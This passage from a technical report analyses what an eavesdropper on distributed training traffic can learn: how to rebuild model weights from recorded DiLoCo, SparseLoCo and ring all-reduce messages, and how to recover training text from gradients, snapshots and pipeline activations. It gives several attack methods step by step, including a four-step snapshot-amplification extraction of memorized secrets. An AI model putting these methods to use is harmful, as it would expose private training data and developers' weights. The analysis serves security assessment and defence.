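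Li and Li report that SOMP, a text attack, still recovered substantial information after participants had trained locally for several steps, and *SPEAR++* reports similar robustness for images. Both studied federated learning with small amounts of data per participant. A pretraining round is so much larger that these experiments give little reason to expect that whole passages could be recovered from one. They are much more relevant to a short fine-tuning run on a small private dataset.

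### Attacks that require changing the model

Some attacks on federated learning work even on large batches because the attacker controls the server. The server can send out altered weights that isolate one example's contribution to the gradient. For instance, it can set the bias of a ReLU unit so low that only one example in the batch activates the unit. The unit's gradient then contains only that example's input, however many others are in the batch.

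*Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack of this type called Decepticons. The training data included 200 planted canaries, which are sentences containing fake private details such as phone numbers. The attack recovered the private part of 137 canaries from GPT-2 and 42 from BERT.

A passive eavesdropper cannot do this, because the sites train with weights they chose themselves. Something similar could happen by accident in a mixture-of-experts model, where each expert's gradient covers only the tokens sent to that expert. If a layer has 256 experts and sends each token to eight of them, a batch of 2 million tokens gives each expert 62,500 on average. With a width of 10,000, an expert would fall below the rank limit if it received fewer than 10,000 tokens, about a sixth of the average.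 The attacker would then know the span of that expert's inputs, but these are internal representations that depend on the surrounding text, so searching the vocabulary would not be enough to identify them.

### Rare tokens

Adding up gradients does not remove the leak from the embedding table. In models that use the table only for input, a row with a nonzero gradient still shows that its token occurred. For a token that makes up a fraction f of the training data, the chance of appearing at least once among n tokens is about

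1 − e^(−nf)

A token that occurs once in every 100 million has a 2% chance of appearing in a site's batch of 2 million tokens, so its appearance tells the eavesdropper something about that batch. Common tokens appear in every batch, so their presence reveals nothing. In a DiLoCo round of 200 million tokens, the same rare token's chance of appearing rises to 86%, and only even rarer tokens are informative. Weight decay and leftover momentum also slightly change the embedding rows of unused tokens during the round, so the eavesdropper has to distinguish these changes from those caused by real use.

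A list of rare tokens might show when a training run began to use text in a certain language or a specialized kind of code, but it is a poor basis for recovering secrets. In FILM, an attack that Gupta and colleagues published in 2022, an eavesdropper who has the model's weights and a participant's gradients collects words from the embedding gradients and uses a language model to arrange them into sentences. When Rashid and colleagues tried FILM on 200 canaries, it produced fluent sentences that resembled the training data, but none contained the private details. Some contained valid-looking phone numbers that were not in the canaries.

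### Testing whether a text was in the data

In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and wants to know whether the model trained on it. This takes far less information than reconstructing an unknown text. An eavesdropper with the current weights could try it by computing the text's gradient, g_x, and taking its dot product with a recorded gradient. If the text was one of n in the batch, the result includes the term ‖g_x‖²/n, and the other texts add noise.

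If all the gradients had equal length and pointed in random directions in a space of M dimensions, the ratio of this signal to the noise would be about √(M/n). If M were the number of weights, the test would be easy, because a model has far more weights than a batch has texts. But gradients of real texts have much in common, so the effective M is much smaller. Whether the test could work on a pretraining batch depends on how much smaller it is.

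Another test needs only a snapshot of the model. The attacker compares the probability that the snapshot assigns to the text with the probability from a reference model that did not train on it:

ratio = P_reference(x) / P_snapshot(x)

A low ratio suggests the text was in the training data. Rashid and colleagues applied this test to a BERT model, using 200 canaries from the training data and 200 similar sentences that were not in it.

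| Model tested | Canaries correctly identified | Other sentences wrongly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Final model | 49 of 200 | 67 of 200 |
| Snapshots from during training | 69 of 200 | 62 of 200 |
| Snapshots with amplified memorization | 99 of 200 | 74 of 200 |

The final model flagged more of the wrong sentences than the right ones. Snapshots taken during training did better, but even the best result in the table included 74 false alarms. The test was hard because the wrong sentences differed from the canaries only in the private details.

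### Memorized text in successive snapshots

Snapshots of a model taken during training can also reveal text that the final model has partly forgotten. An eavesdropper who has rebuilt the weights has a snapshot for every round. Rashid and colleagues studied a participant in federated learning who receives such snapshots. In each of 700 rounds, 20 of the 100 participants trained, and one or more of the 100 had canaries in their data. The model's memory of the canaries was strongest in the rounds when those participants trained, and it faded in between.

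The passive version of the attack has four steps:

1. The attacker saves snapshots of the shared model.
2. The attacker looks for snapshots in which certain layers, mostly near the end of the model, have changed in a way that is typical of training on unusual strings such as card numbers. With one targeted participant, this found 86% of the relevant rounds, and 82% of the rounds it picked were correct.
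3. In a private copy of each of these snapshots, the attacker pushes the same layers further in the direction in which they had already moved. This amplifies what the model has memorized.
4. The attacker gives the copy the beginning of a sentence, such as a request to call a certain person, and collects the three most likely continuations.

This attack recovered the private details of 125 of 200 canaries from a version of Gemma with 2 billion weights, and 111 from GPT-2. That was 15–18% better than prompting the snapshots without step 3. On 125 real private passages from the energy company Enron's emails, amplification made little difference compared with prompting the same snapshots directly. More canaries leaked when Rashid and colleagues repeated them more often in the training data.

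An eavesdropper could carry out all four steps without interfering with the training, but would need to know how the sensitive sentences begin. The experiments also used fine-tuning on small datasets, with five passes through a participant's data in each round. Pretraining usually goes through most texts only once or a few times, which gives the model less opportunity to memorize them. Strings that recur throughout the data, such as a password copied into many files, are the most likely to leak this way.

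## Does compressing the updates limit what leaks?

DiLoCo makes exchanges between sites less frequent, but each message still has one number for every weight. On slow links, developers also compress the messages, and one of the strongest methods discards more than 98% of the values and rounds the rest to 2 bits. This doesn't hinder an eavesdropper who wants the weights, because the sites update the shared model with the same compressed numbers that cross the link. Compression does make training data harder to recover, but attackers who adapted to it have recovered recognizable images from heavily compressed updates.

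### Three ways to shrink an update

Take four entries of an update: (0.82, −0.11, 0.05, −0.46).

Quantization stores each entry with fewer bits. Two bits allow four values, for example −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Rounding each entry to the nearest of these gives (0.75, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25). The entries now take up 8 bits instead of 128, but rounding distorts the small ones most in relative terms. The entry 0.05, for example, has become 0.25, five times its original value.

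Sparsification sends some entries and treats the others as zero. The usual rule, top-k, keeps the k entries farthest from zero. With k = 2, the example becomes (0.82, 0, 0, −0.46). The sender also has to transmit the positions of the kept entries, which can take more space than their values.

Low-rank approximation compresses a whole table of numbers at once. A table with the rows (2, 4, 6), (1, 2, 3) and (3, 6, 9) is the outer product of (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3), so six numbers can replace nine. A sum of r outer products describes a table of m rows and n columns with r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. Real updates rarely equal such a sum exactly, so the sender looks for r outer products whose sum comes close.

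### SparseLoCo and error feedback

SparseLoCo, which Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) present in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combines sparsification and quantization. Each site i has a private buffer, e_i, with one entry per weight, all starting at zero. A round goes as follows:

1. The site trains for H steps and computes its pseudo-gradient: Δ_i = θ_before − θ_after
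2. It adds what earlier rounds left over, reduced by 5%: s_i = 0.95e_i + Δ_i
3. It keeps the largest entries, rounds them to 2 bits and sends the result: m_i = Q(Top-k(s_i))
4. It stores everything it did not send, including the rounding errors: e_i ← s_i − m_i
5. Every site averages the messages from all sites. Call the average m.
6. Every site applies the average to the shared weights: θ ← θ − αm

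Steps 2 and 4 are called error feedback. Suppose a site's pseudo-gradient is (1.0, 0.6, −0.2) in each of three successive rounds, and the site sends only the largest entry each time, without rounding it.

| Round | Pseudo-gradient plus leftovers | Sent | Left in the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, 0.60, −0.20) | (1.00, 0, 0) | (0, 0.60, −0.20) |
| 2 | (1.00, 1.17, −0.39) | (0, 1.17, 0) | (1.00, 0, −0.39) |
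| 3 | (1.95, 0.60, −0.57) | (1.95, 0, 0) | (0, 0.60, −0.57) |

The second entry is left out of round 1 but is sent in round 2, along with most of the value held back earlier. The third is still accumulating in the buffer.

SparseLoCo applies top-k separately to blocks of 4,096 entries, so 12 bits are enough to give a position within a block. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that used the method to train a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Each site sent 64 entries per block, or 1.56%. Each entry sent took 12 bits for its position and 2 for its value, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction.

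The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, scoring 80.6% to Llama's 84.3%. The two models had different training data, so these scores show only that such heavy compression can produce a competitive model. Sarfi and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, training a model with 512 million weights across eight sites that exchanged updates every 15 steps. Sending 3.12% of the entries gave a loss (prediction error) of 2.70, compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for ordinary data parallelism. Rounding to 2 bits did no measurable harm, but rounding to 1 bit raised the loss to 4.79.

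### Other compressed forms of DiLoCo

In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) send every entry in 4 bits, one for the sign and three for a power of two. The receiving sites add up the entries at 32 bits. A model with 1 billion weights, trained on 250 billion tokens, reached a loss of 2.45, the same as with data parallelism. They also tried dropping entries, but this gave clearly worse models. Sarfi and colleagues had the same problem when they added top-k to ordinary DiLoCo, even with error feedback. They suspect that outer momentum keeps repeating the few large entries in later rounds. SparseLoCo has no outer momentum, and its buffers seem to replace it.

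In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) replace each matrix in the pseudo-gradient with a low-rank approximation, then round the result to 4 bits. They chose these two methods because machines can add up such messages in an all-reduce, which is difficult with top-k. Each site compares its own pseudo-gradient with the average it gets back and adds the difference to its next pseudo-gradient. In a test with 107 billion weights, the initial rank was 2,048, which halves the number of values for a square matrix 8,192 entries wide.

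After 4,000 steps, that model's loss was 4.20, compared with 4.02 without compression and 3.90 with an uncompressed exchange at every step. Qi and colleagues call the degradation negligible, but if the loss is in the usual units, the 0.30 increase from 3.90 to 4.20 means about 35% higher perplexity. More than half of that increase comes from the compression.

Miahi and Belilovsky designed PULSELoCo for reinforcement learning with trainers at several sites. It compresses the updates that trainers send each other, while their lossless patches, described earlier, carry new weights to the rollout machines. Each trainer adds the values it has held back from earlier rounds to its pseudo-gradient, then sends only the entries that would change a weight's 16-bit value. It sends these entries at 32 bits and keeps the rest for later. In tests on models with up to 7 billion weights, trainers sent 3.6–5.2%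 of the entries, and the models did as well on mathematics problems as those trained with DiLoCo. Templar Research's *Introducing PULSELoCo* notes that the message sizes are calculated, not measured on a network.

| Method | What a site sends | Reduction from a full 32-bit update | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseLoCo, 72 billion weights | 1.56% of entries, 2 bits each | 146 times | Competitive, but no controlled comparison |
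| Streaming DiLoCo, 1 billion | All entries, 4 bits each | 8 times | None found |
| DiLoCoX, 107 billion | Low-rank tables, 4 bits per value | About 16 times | Loss up by 0.18 |
| PULSELoCo, 7 billion | 3.6–5.2% of entries, 32 bits each | 17 times | None found |

The compression ratios that the developers report are higher because they also count the exchanges that local training avoids. DiLoCoX's factor of 1,000, for example, is the product of a factor of 125 from taking 125 local steps per exchange, a factor of 2 from low-rank compression, and a factor of 4 from reducing 16-bit values to 4 bits.

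### The weights remain exposed

After T rounds of SparseLoCo, the shared weights are

θ_T = θ_0 − α(m_1 + m_2 + … + m_T)

where m_t is now the average message in round t. In the example with three weights, the site's pseudo-gradients add up to (3.0, 1.8, −0.6), but it has sent only (2.95, 1.17, 0). An eavesdropper who adds up the messages gets the second list. This is no disadvantage, since it is also the site's entire contribution to the shared model. The rest is still in the buffer or has faded away through the 5% reduction, so the sites' own copies of the model do not contain it either.

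The eavesdropper does not need to know the buffers, the 5% reduction or the number of entries each site keeps, because these affect what a site sends but not how the other sites use it. The starting weights are as important as before.

SparseLoCo even makes eavesdropping easier in one respect. It has no outer momentum, so someone who starts recording late needs only the current weights and all later messages. DiLoCoX, Streaming DiLoCo and PULSELoCo keep the outer momentum, so an eavesdropper has to replay it, as in plain DiLoCo.

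A real run can still involve some guesswork. In the Covenant-72B run, Lidin and colleagues lowered α from 1 to 0.65 late in training because progress had slowed. An eavesdropper who missed this would make every later step 54% too long. The system also rescaled unusually large contributions before averaging them, but anyone with the messages can repeat that calculation. (The developers published this model's weights, so in this case nobody needs to reconstruct them.)

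Compression also makes the recording much smaller. In the earlier storage example, a DiLoCo run with a trillion weights, the Covenant-72B settings would shrink each message from 2 terabytes to about 27 gigabytes. The whole recording would take up 109 terabytes and fit on five hard drives instead of about 330.

PULSELoCo's rule for choosing entries may also let an eavesdropper who lacks the starting weights estimate the rough size of some of them over many rounds, though not their signs. A trainer sends an entry when it would take the weight across the boundary between two 16-bit values. These boundaries are farther apart for larger weights, with gaps of about 0.00006 around 0.012 and about 0.004 around 0.6. If a trainer repeatedly sends entries of about 0.00005 for some weight, that weight is probably small. This is a deduction from the rule, not an experimental result, and rough sizes would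 not be enough to run the model.

### How compression affects attacks on the data

Attacks that rely on exact patterns in the gradient are the easiest to disrupt. In the earlier example of DAGER's span test, the gradient's columns were (1.1, −0.4, 1.5) and (0, 0.6, −0.6), and only "river" and "bank" passed. If the sender drops the smallest nonzero entry, −0.4, neither word is in the span any more. But they are still the closest to it:

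| Token | In the batch? | Distance from the span |
|---|---|---|
| bank | Yes | 0.19 |
| river | Yes | 0.37 |
| loan | No | 0.83 |
| boat | No | 1.06 |
| tree | No | 1.53 |

A strict test now rejects every token, but an attacker who ranks the tokens by distance still finds the right ones. This is probably also why TIGER, which looks for the closest tokens, worked better than DAGER on gradients rounded to 16 bits. Dropping 98% of the entries would do far more damage than dropping one.

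Low-rank approximation gives small batches little protection from the span test, because their gradients already have low rank. A rank-2,048 approximation can exactly reproduce a layer's gradient for any batch of up to 2,048 tokens, so only the rounding that follows would disturb it. This matters more for plain gradients than for DiLoCoX, where each site's many AdamW steps already disrupt the span.

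### Tests of compression as a defense

In their 2019 paper on gradient inversion, Zhu and colleagues also looked for defenses. They judged pruning, which sets small gradient entries to zero, to be the most effective one that leaves the training setup unchanged. Later studies also recommended quantization. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022) disputed this in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, arguing that compression had looked safe because the attacks were weak. Their attack on image classifiers has four steps:

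1. The attacker represents each unknown image by a version with a quarter of its width and height. For a color image of 128 × 128 pixels, this reduces the unknowns from 49,152 numbers to 3,072.
2. The attacker enlarges these small images and computes the update they would produce.
3. The attacker adjusts the small images until this update is close to the compressed one.
4. A neural network trained to repair degraded photographs sharpens the result.

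Yue and colleagues tested this on batches of 16 photographs, with five rounds of local training on each batch. The participant sent the resulting difference in weights, which is a small pseudo-gradient. Rounding each entry to 3 bits left the photographs recognizable, and so did setting 95% of the entries to zero.

Yue and colleagues also tried sending only the sign of each entry, which takes one bit. An attacker cannot match signs by small adjustments, because a sign either stays the same or flips. They therefore replaced the sign of the attacker's own update with a smooth curve that runs from −1 to 1. The reconstructions had less contrast but still showed the main objects and the layout of the background.

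The same attack defeated Soteria and PRECODE, two defenses designed specifically to prevent gradient inversion, both of which had stopped earlier attacks. Soteria alters an image's internal representation in one layer, and PRECODE inserts a block that adds randomness between two layers.

These results show that compression is an unreliable defense, but the attacker had considerable advantages. The attacker knew the model's weights and the photographs' labels, and the displayed results come from LeNet, a small network. The sharpening network was also trained on ImageNet, the same collection the private photographs came from, so some of the fine detail may come from that training rather than from the intercepted updates.

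Feng and colleagues report that their GRAB attack, which targets text, withstood both pruning and added noise on BERT-type models. This suggests that pruning is a weak defense for text as well as images.

### From these tests to a compressed training run

The update that Yue and colleagues attacked differs greatly from one that a site would send during pretraining.

| | The 2022 image tests | A site's update in the Covenant-72B run |
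|---|---|---|
| Data behind one update | 16 photographs | 5,760 sequences of 2,048 tokens |
| Local training | 5 passes over the same photographs | 30 steps |
| Local optimizer | Plain gradient descent | AdamW |
| Strongest compression | 1 bit per weight | 0.22 bits per weight, including positions |
| Leftovers from earlier rounds | None | Yes |

The smaller size of a compressed update does not by itself rule out recovering the training text. A compressed Covenant-72B update is about 2 gigabytes. The 11.8 million tokens behind it would fit into 27 megabytes, at 18 bits per token based on the size of the model's vocabulary. The update is therefore still about 74 times larger than the text. The main difficulty is separating so many examples, as it is without compression.

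Error feedback makes this harder. If sites chose all weights equally often, each weight's entry would cross the link once in 64 rounds. With the 5% reduction per round, the entry would contain the equivalent of about 19 rounds of pseudo-gradients. An attacker trying to match a single message would have to account for data from many earlier rounds. In practice, sites send some entries much more often than others, so the amount of mixing varies across the model.

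Error feedback can also make it harder to tell when a rare token occurred. If a model uses its embedding table only for input, the rows of tokens that did not occur barely change, so top-k tends to select entries from the rows of tokens that did. But it may select the rows of more common tokens in the same block first, so that a rare token's row is sent several rounds later. The eavesdropper would still learn that the token had occurred.

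Sparse messages can also reveal more about where the data came from. When many sites use an all-reduce, much of the traffic consists of partial sums of their updates. In the Covenant-72B run, each site instead uploaded its own message for the others to download, so someone who could read the uploads would have every site's update separately. Sarfi and colleagues point out that sites can also combine sparse messages with an all-reduce, so this exposure depends on how the developer sets up the exchange.

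Compression offers no protection against attacks on the model itself, such as membership inference or prompting snapshots to extract memorized strings. It may change what a model memorizes, but the eavesdropper's copy still contains whatever the shared weights have memorized.

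## What can be learned from only part of the traffic?

An eavesdropper may tap only one of several cables or miss some rounds. How much information they lose depends mainly on how the sites add up their updates. In the most common arrangement for large messages, the traffic in one direction on a single cable contains nearly all of the combined update.

### One line of a ring

In a ring all-reduce, each site sends only to the next site in a circle. Suppose sites A, B, C and D each cut their update into four equal chunks. Let a1 be site A's share of chunk 1, and let T1 be the finished total, a1 + b1 + c1 + d1. *Demystifying NCCL* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's communication library, describes two phases. In the first, each site receives a partial sum, adds its own share and passes the result on. In the second, the finished totals, such as T1, travel round the circle unchanged.

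| Step | A to B | B to C | C to D | D to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 | b2 | c3 | d4 |
| 2 | d4 + a4 | a1 + b1 | b2 + c2 | c3 + d3 |
| 3 | c3 + d3 + a3 | d4 + a4 + b4 | a1 + b1 + c1 | b2 + c2 + d2 |
| 4 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T1 |
| 5 | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
| 6 | T4 | T1 | T2 | T3 |

Someone who taps only the line from A to B gets T1, T2 and T4. Site B computes T3 itself, so A never sends it to B. The closest this line comes to carrying T3 is c3 + d3 + a3, which lacks only B's share.

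With N sites, one line carries the finished totals for N − 1 of the N chunks, which is 75% of the update for four sites and 90% for ten. The eavesdropper can estimate the last chunk's average from the shares of every site except B. This estimate is off by 1/N of the difference between B's share and the average of the others. Adding sites therefore makes the data from a single tap more complete. If the ring stays the same, the error affects the same weights in every round, but much of it should cancel out over time if the sites train on similar data.

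*The Life of a Token* (2026) gives the total traffic in a ring of N sites as 2(N − 1) times the size of the update. Each line carries an equal share, which for four sites is 1.5 times the size of the update. Half of that is partial sums, which an eavesdropper who wants only the weights can mostly discard.

With two sites, the line from A to B carries a1 and T2. An eavesdropper on that line gets the finished total for half of the weights but only A's share for the other half, so reconstructing the full total requires both directions. Long optical links usually have a separate fiber for each direction, so this can mean tapping two fibers. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) proves that in any all-reduce, every piece of data must cross the boundary between two groups at least once each way. A recording of both directions therefore contains either the total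 or the two shares that make it up.

Other arrangements expose different amounts on a single line. In a tree, sites send sums up to a root, which sends the finished total back down, so a line leading down carries the whole total. *GC3* (2022), a paper on programming such exchanges, describes a method called All Pairs, in which each participant adds up one chunk and sends the total directly to all the others.

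| Arrangement | What one line carries in one direction |
|---|---|
| Ring of N sites | Finished totals for N − 1 of N chunks |
| Tree, away from the root | All finished totals |
| Tree, toward the root | Only the sum from the sender's branch |
| All Pairs with N sites | The finished total for 1 of N chunks |
| Central syncer to a distant learner | The new weights themselves |

All Pairs is the best of these at limiting what a tap on one line reveals, but its developers recommend it for small messages. *Demystifying NCCL* reports that rings were fastest for large messages in its tests, and model updates are very large.

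### Parallel cables and sprayed packets

Operators can also send the traffic between two sites over several parallel cables, each carrying part of it. In the hierarchical all-reduce that NVIDIA uses, each machine exchanges one slice of the update with its counterpart at the other site. If each of eight cables always carries the same eighth of the slices, a tap on one cable captures every update for an eighth of the weights and nothing for the rest.

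Some networks go further and send successive packets of the same message along different routes. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes MRC (Multipath Reliable Connection), which OpenAI and Microsoft use in their largest training clusters. A connection typically has 128 to 256 paths, and the sender changes path with every packet. The paths are spread equally over four or eight parallel networks called planes, so a tap on one of eight planes would catch about an eighth of the packets. Each packet includes the memory address where the receiver should write its data. An eavesdropper who can read the packets could use these addresses to order the captured packets and find the gaps.

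Spraying damages a reconstruction far more than a fixed division does. Over 2,000 DiLoCo rounds, the eavesdropper would catch about 250 of each weight's updates and could multiply their sum by eight to estimate the total. If the updates to a weight all have the same size and direction, this estimate is typically off by about 6%. If their directions are unrelated, the typical error is 2.6 times the weight's actual net change, which is worse than assuming the weight never changed.

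When the full weights are sent repeatedly, each transfer fills some of the gaps. An eavesdropper who catches a random eighth of the weights each time will have seen 74% of them after 10 transfers and 99% after 35, though some values will be out of date.

OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes MRC as a way to improve performance and resilience in large clusters. MRC's developers did not design it for secrecy. Araujo and colleagues mention in one sentence that an extension of their addressing scheme forwards traffic between clusters, but they don't describe the cables. Hundreds of paths inside a building may lead to only a few long-distance cables, and a tap there would catch much more than an eighth of the traffic.

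### Missed rounds

In a system without outer momentum, such as SparseLoCo, an eavesdropper who misses one round reconstructs the weights with an error equal to that round's step. Like an error in the starting weights, this error does not shrink in later rounds.

Outer momentum makes the error larger, because a missed pseudo-gradient also affects the real model's later steps. If the eavesdropper in the earlier two-weight example misses round 2 and treats its pseudo-gradient of (0.4, 0.4) as zero, the copy ends at (1.1, 1.225) while the real model ends at (0.75, 0.875), an error of (0.35, 0.35). In a long run with η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9, the error from missing Δ_t starts at 1.33Δ_t and grows to about 7Δ_t.

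The error from missing a few rounds is still small compared with the model's total movement over the run. Suppose every round moves the model by the same distance. If all the steps point the same way, missing a fraction q of them leaves a relative error of q. If their directions are unrelated, the steps partly cancel and the relative error is √q. Missing one round out of 2,000 therefore gives an error between 0.05% and 2.2%, and missing 20 gives an error between 1% and 10%.

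The error lasts until the eavesdropper captures a full copy of the weights. If the sites exchange ordinary gradients, weight decay also slowly shrinks the error, just as it shrinks an error in the starting weights. Some systems regularly send a fresh copy of the weights. With a distant syncer, as in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a missed fragment is out of date for only one more cycle, because the syncer then sends that fragment's new weights. The value patches used in reinforcement learning also overwrite errors, but only in the weights they list.

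### Taps that catch only some layers

When sites synchronize the model in fragments, a short recording contains only some of the layers. Streaming DiLoCo (Douillard et al.) fixes the schedule before training starts. With two fragments and 100 local steps between synchronizations of each, sites send the first fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. An eavesdropper who knows the schedule can tell which layers each message belongs to.

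Their 1-billion-weight model has 24 layers in eight fragments of three, and one fragment crosses the network every 12 or 13 training steps. Someone who listens for 25 steps gets updates for about six layers. By default, the three layers in a fragment are spread through the model, for example layers 1, 9 and 17, so even a short recording covers early, middle and late layers.

*Cross-region Model Training with Communication-Computation Overlapping and Delay Compensation* (2025) proposes a flexible schedule that sends fast-changing fragments more often, so a short interception is more likely to capture the layers that are changing most. Every fragment is still sent at least once every H steps, so intercepting H steps of traffic is enough to capture them all under either schedule.

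### How incomplete can the weights be?

Finished models tolerate small errors spread over all their weights. Developers routinely run models with weights rounded to 4 bits, which allows only 16 values. If the weights follow a bell curve and the 16 values are evenly spaced across three standard deviations on either side of zero, the typical rounding error is about 12% of a typical weight. Practical methods round more carefully, but the figure suggests a copy could survive random errors of a few percent.

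Errors from missed rounds are less random than rounding errors. They lie in the directions training was moving the model, so they might do more harm than rounding errors of the same size.

Models can also work with many weights missing, if the missing weights are well chosen. SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) sets at least half of a very large model's weights to zero with little loss of accuracy. But it starts with the complete model, selects which weights to remove, and adjusts the others to compensate. An eavesdropper cannot choose which weights travel on the untapped cable and does not know their values.

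The same problem applies to missing layers. Each layer of a language model adds its output to its input, so a signal can still reach the next layer when one is missing. In 2024, Gromov and colleagues removed up to half of the layers from published models before scores on question-answering tests fell sharply. They removed the block of layers that seemed to matter least, then trained the models a little more to repair the damage. Their result does not show that a model would work without every eighth layer, and no model can process text without its embedding table.

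Douillard and colleagues tested imperfect updates during training. Applying updates up to 10 steps late raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Dropping entries from the updates hurt the models more than rounding did, and dropping them at random was especially harmful. An eavesdropper with a patchy recording also loses entries at random, and is worse off than the sites in this test. Later training can make up for a lost update to the real model, but the recorded updates were computed without regard to errors in the eavesdropper's copy.

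An eavesdropper who captured most of a model's layers could keep those fixed and try to train replacements for the rest. If the training run started from a published model, that model's layers could fill the gaps instead. No one knows how well either method would work, but it probably depends on how many layers are missing. Combining parts of a pipeline captured at different times raises a similar problem.

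### Training data from a fraction of a gradient

An attacker can recover text from a much smaller part of the gradient than is needed to rebuild the model. In *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, Li, Xu and Dras (2024) adapted LAMP, an attack that adjusts a guess until its gradient matches the intercepted one, to compare only selected parts of the gradient. They tested it on a BERT model with 109 million weights, using short sentences from a grammar dataset. The smallest part they tried was a single table in one attention layer, such as the query table, which helps determine which other tokens each token takes information from.

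| Part of the gradient used | Share of the model's weights | ROUGE-1, one sentence | Two sentences | Four sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (LAMP) | 100% | 89.9 | 71.2 | 50.3 |
| All transformer layers | 77.69% | 87.8 | 76.3 | 54.3 |
| First layer | 6.47% | 67.0 | 57.5 | 43.2 |
| Query table in the first layer | 0.54% | 79.9 | 45.7 | 39.3 |

The middle layers leaked more than the first. For a single sentence, any one of layers 6 to 9 gave results comparable to the full gradient, as did a few individual tables. The small parts revealed less about word order. For one sentence, the first query table gave a ROUGE-2 score of 26.6, compared with 58.0 for the full gradient.

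These scores are rough, since each is an average over only 10 batches. The first query table alone gave better results than the whole first layer, which contains it. Extra information cannot in principle make the text harder to identify, so the search must sometimes have returned a wrong answer.

The attacker in these tests lacked part of the gradient but had all the model's weights, which an eavesdropper with a partial recording often cannot reconstruct.

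The attack in *DAGER* also needs only a small part of the gradient. It uses the gradients of the query matrices in two attention layers, and in the smallest GPT-2 model these matrices hold about 1% of the weights. TIGER, the attack by Kalikman and colleagues, uses more layers but does not need the gradient of the embedding table.

Even part of one table can be enough for a span test. The test needs at least as many columns of the gradient as there are tokens in the batch. In the earlier example, finding both "river" and "bank" took two columns. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an eighth of the columns (512) is enough for a batch of up to 512 tokens if the output errors are varied enough. PyTorch normally stores a linear layer one output at a time, so a continuous slice of the gradient mostly consists of whole columns. Sprayed packets would leave gaps within the columns, which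 the attacker would have to fill in first.

The first step of the ring also helps an attacker, because a1 comes from site A alone. If that quarter of the model includes the right layers, the attacker has to separate the tokens of only one site instead of four.

LoRA fine-tuning trains two narrow tables alongside each selected weight table, so its gradients are much smaller from the outset. *MineGrad* (2026) studies an attack by a server that receives such gradients from 100 users. When the narrow tables have width 4, the attack recovers four tokens from each layer's gradients. The paper also examines whether combining several layers recovers more of the text.

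For pretraining, batch size remains a bigger obstacle to the attacker than an incomplete recording. Even an eighth of a trillion-weight gradient contains about 30,000 numbers for each of the 4 million tokens in the batch, which is plenty to check a guess against.

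## What do activations and backward signals reveal in pipeline training?

In pipeline training, each site holds only some of the model's layers, and the sites send each other activations and backward signals. Data parallelism protects pretraining text mainly by summing gradients over millions of tokens. A pipeline lacks this protection because an activation message keeps every token separate. However, the weights stay at their sites, and most ways of reading the activations require knowing at least some of those weights.

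### The traffic of a cross-site pipeline

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and layers 10,000 values wide, with the first half of the layers at site A and the second half at site B. For each token, A sends B 10,000 numbers, or 20 kilobytes at 16 bits each. The backward signal has the same shape, so B sends the same amount back. With batches of 4 million tokens, each training step sends 80 gigabytes in each direction.

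| Method | Average traffic per step, each direction | Over 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients at every step | 2 TB | 400 PB |
| Pipeline with one crossing | 80 GB | 16 PB |
| DiLoCo with 100 local steps | 20 GB | 4 PB |

The training text is far smaller than any of these. At 17 bits per token, all 800 billion tokens in this run would fit into 1.7 terabytes. An eavesdropper who could turn activations into text as they arrived could store the text on an ordinary hard drive.

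Pipelines are less common between sites than data parallelism, partly because they depend more on the link. Site B cannot process a microbatch until site A's activations arrive, and A cannot finish its work until B's backward signal returns. Developers hide much of this delay by keeping many microbatches in progress, but a failure at either site still stops both. Meta's engineers found that pipelines between buildings were the better option only for mixture-of-experts models.

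Most publicly known long-distance pipelines are research projects. A 2024 study by Gandhi and colleagues and the 2025 system CrossPipe both introduced pipeline schedules for distant data centers. Pluralis Research, a company that wants strangers to train models together over the internet, also works on pipelines. *Unextractable Protocol Models*, a paper by its researchers Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), mentions a public run in 2025 that trained a model with 7.5 billion weights this way. That run compressed the activations without losing information, so the compressed data still contained everything an eavesdropper would need.

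Long and colleagues also note that pipelines need less communication relative to computation as models grow. Doubling a model's width doubles the size of an activation but roughly quadruples the number of weights in each layer, so cross-site pipelines could become more attractive for very large models.

### Why a large batch gives no cover

In the earlier example, the gradient mixed together the inputs for two tokens, (2, −1, 3) for "river" and (1, 1, 0) for "bank". Someone who records activations at the same point sees each input in its own row. More tokens in the batch would add more rows without changing these two.

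After a few layers, a token's row is no longer its embedding, because attention has mixed in information from earlier tokens in the same text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, despite this mixing, two different texts almost always produce different activations at their last token in a decoder such as GPT or Llama. One token's activation therefore determines the entire text up to that point.

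Their proof considers two different texts, s and s′, and the squared distance between their last activations as a function of the model's weights θ:

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

It then has three steps:

1. The model consists of very smooth operations (real-analytic ones, in mathematical terms), so D is equally smooth. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen weights have no chance of landing in it.
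2. D is not zero for all weights, because it is possible to choose weights that copy the first difference between the texts into the last activation.
3. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of possible weights, but it cannot flatten a solid region into one of these thin sets. Training therefore does not make the two activations equal.

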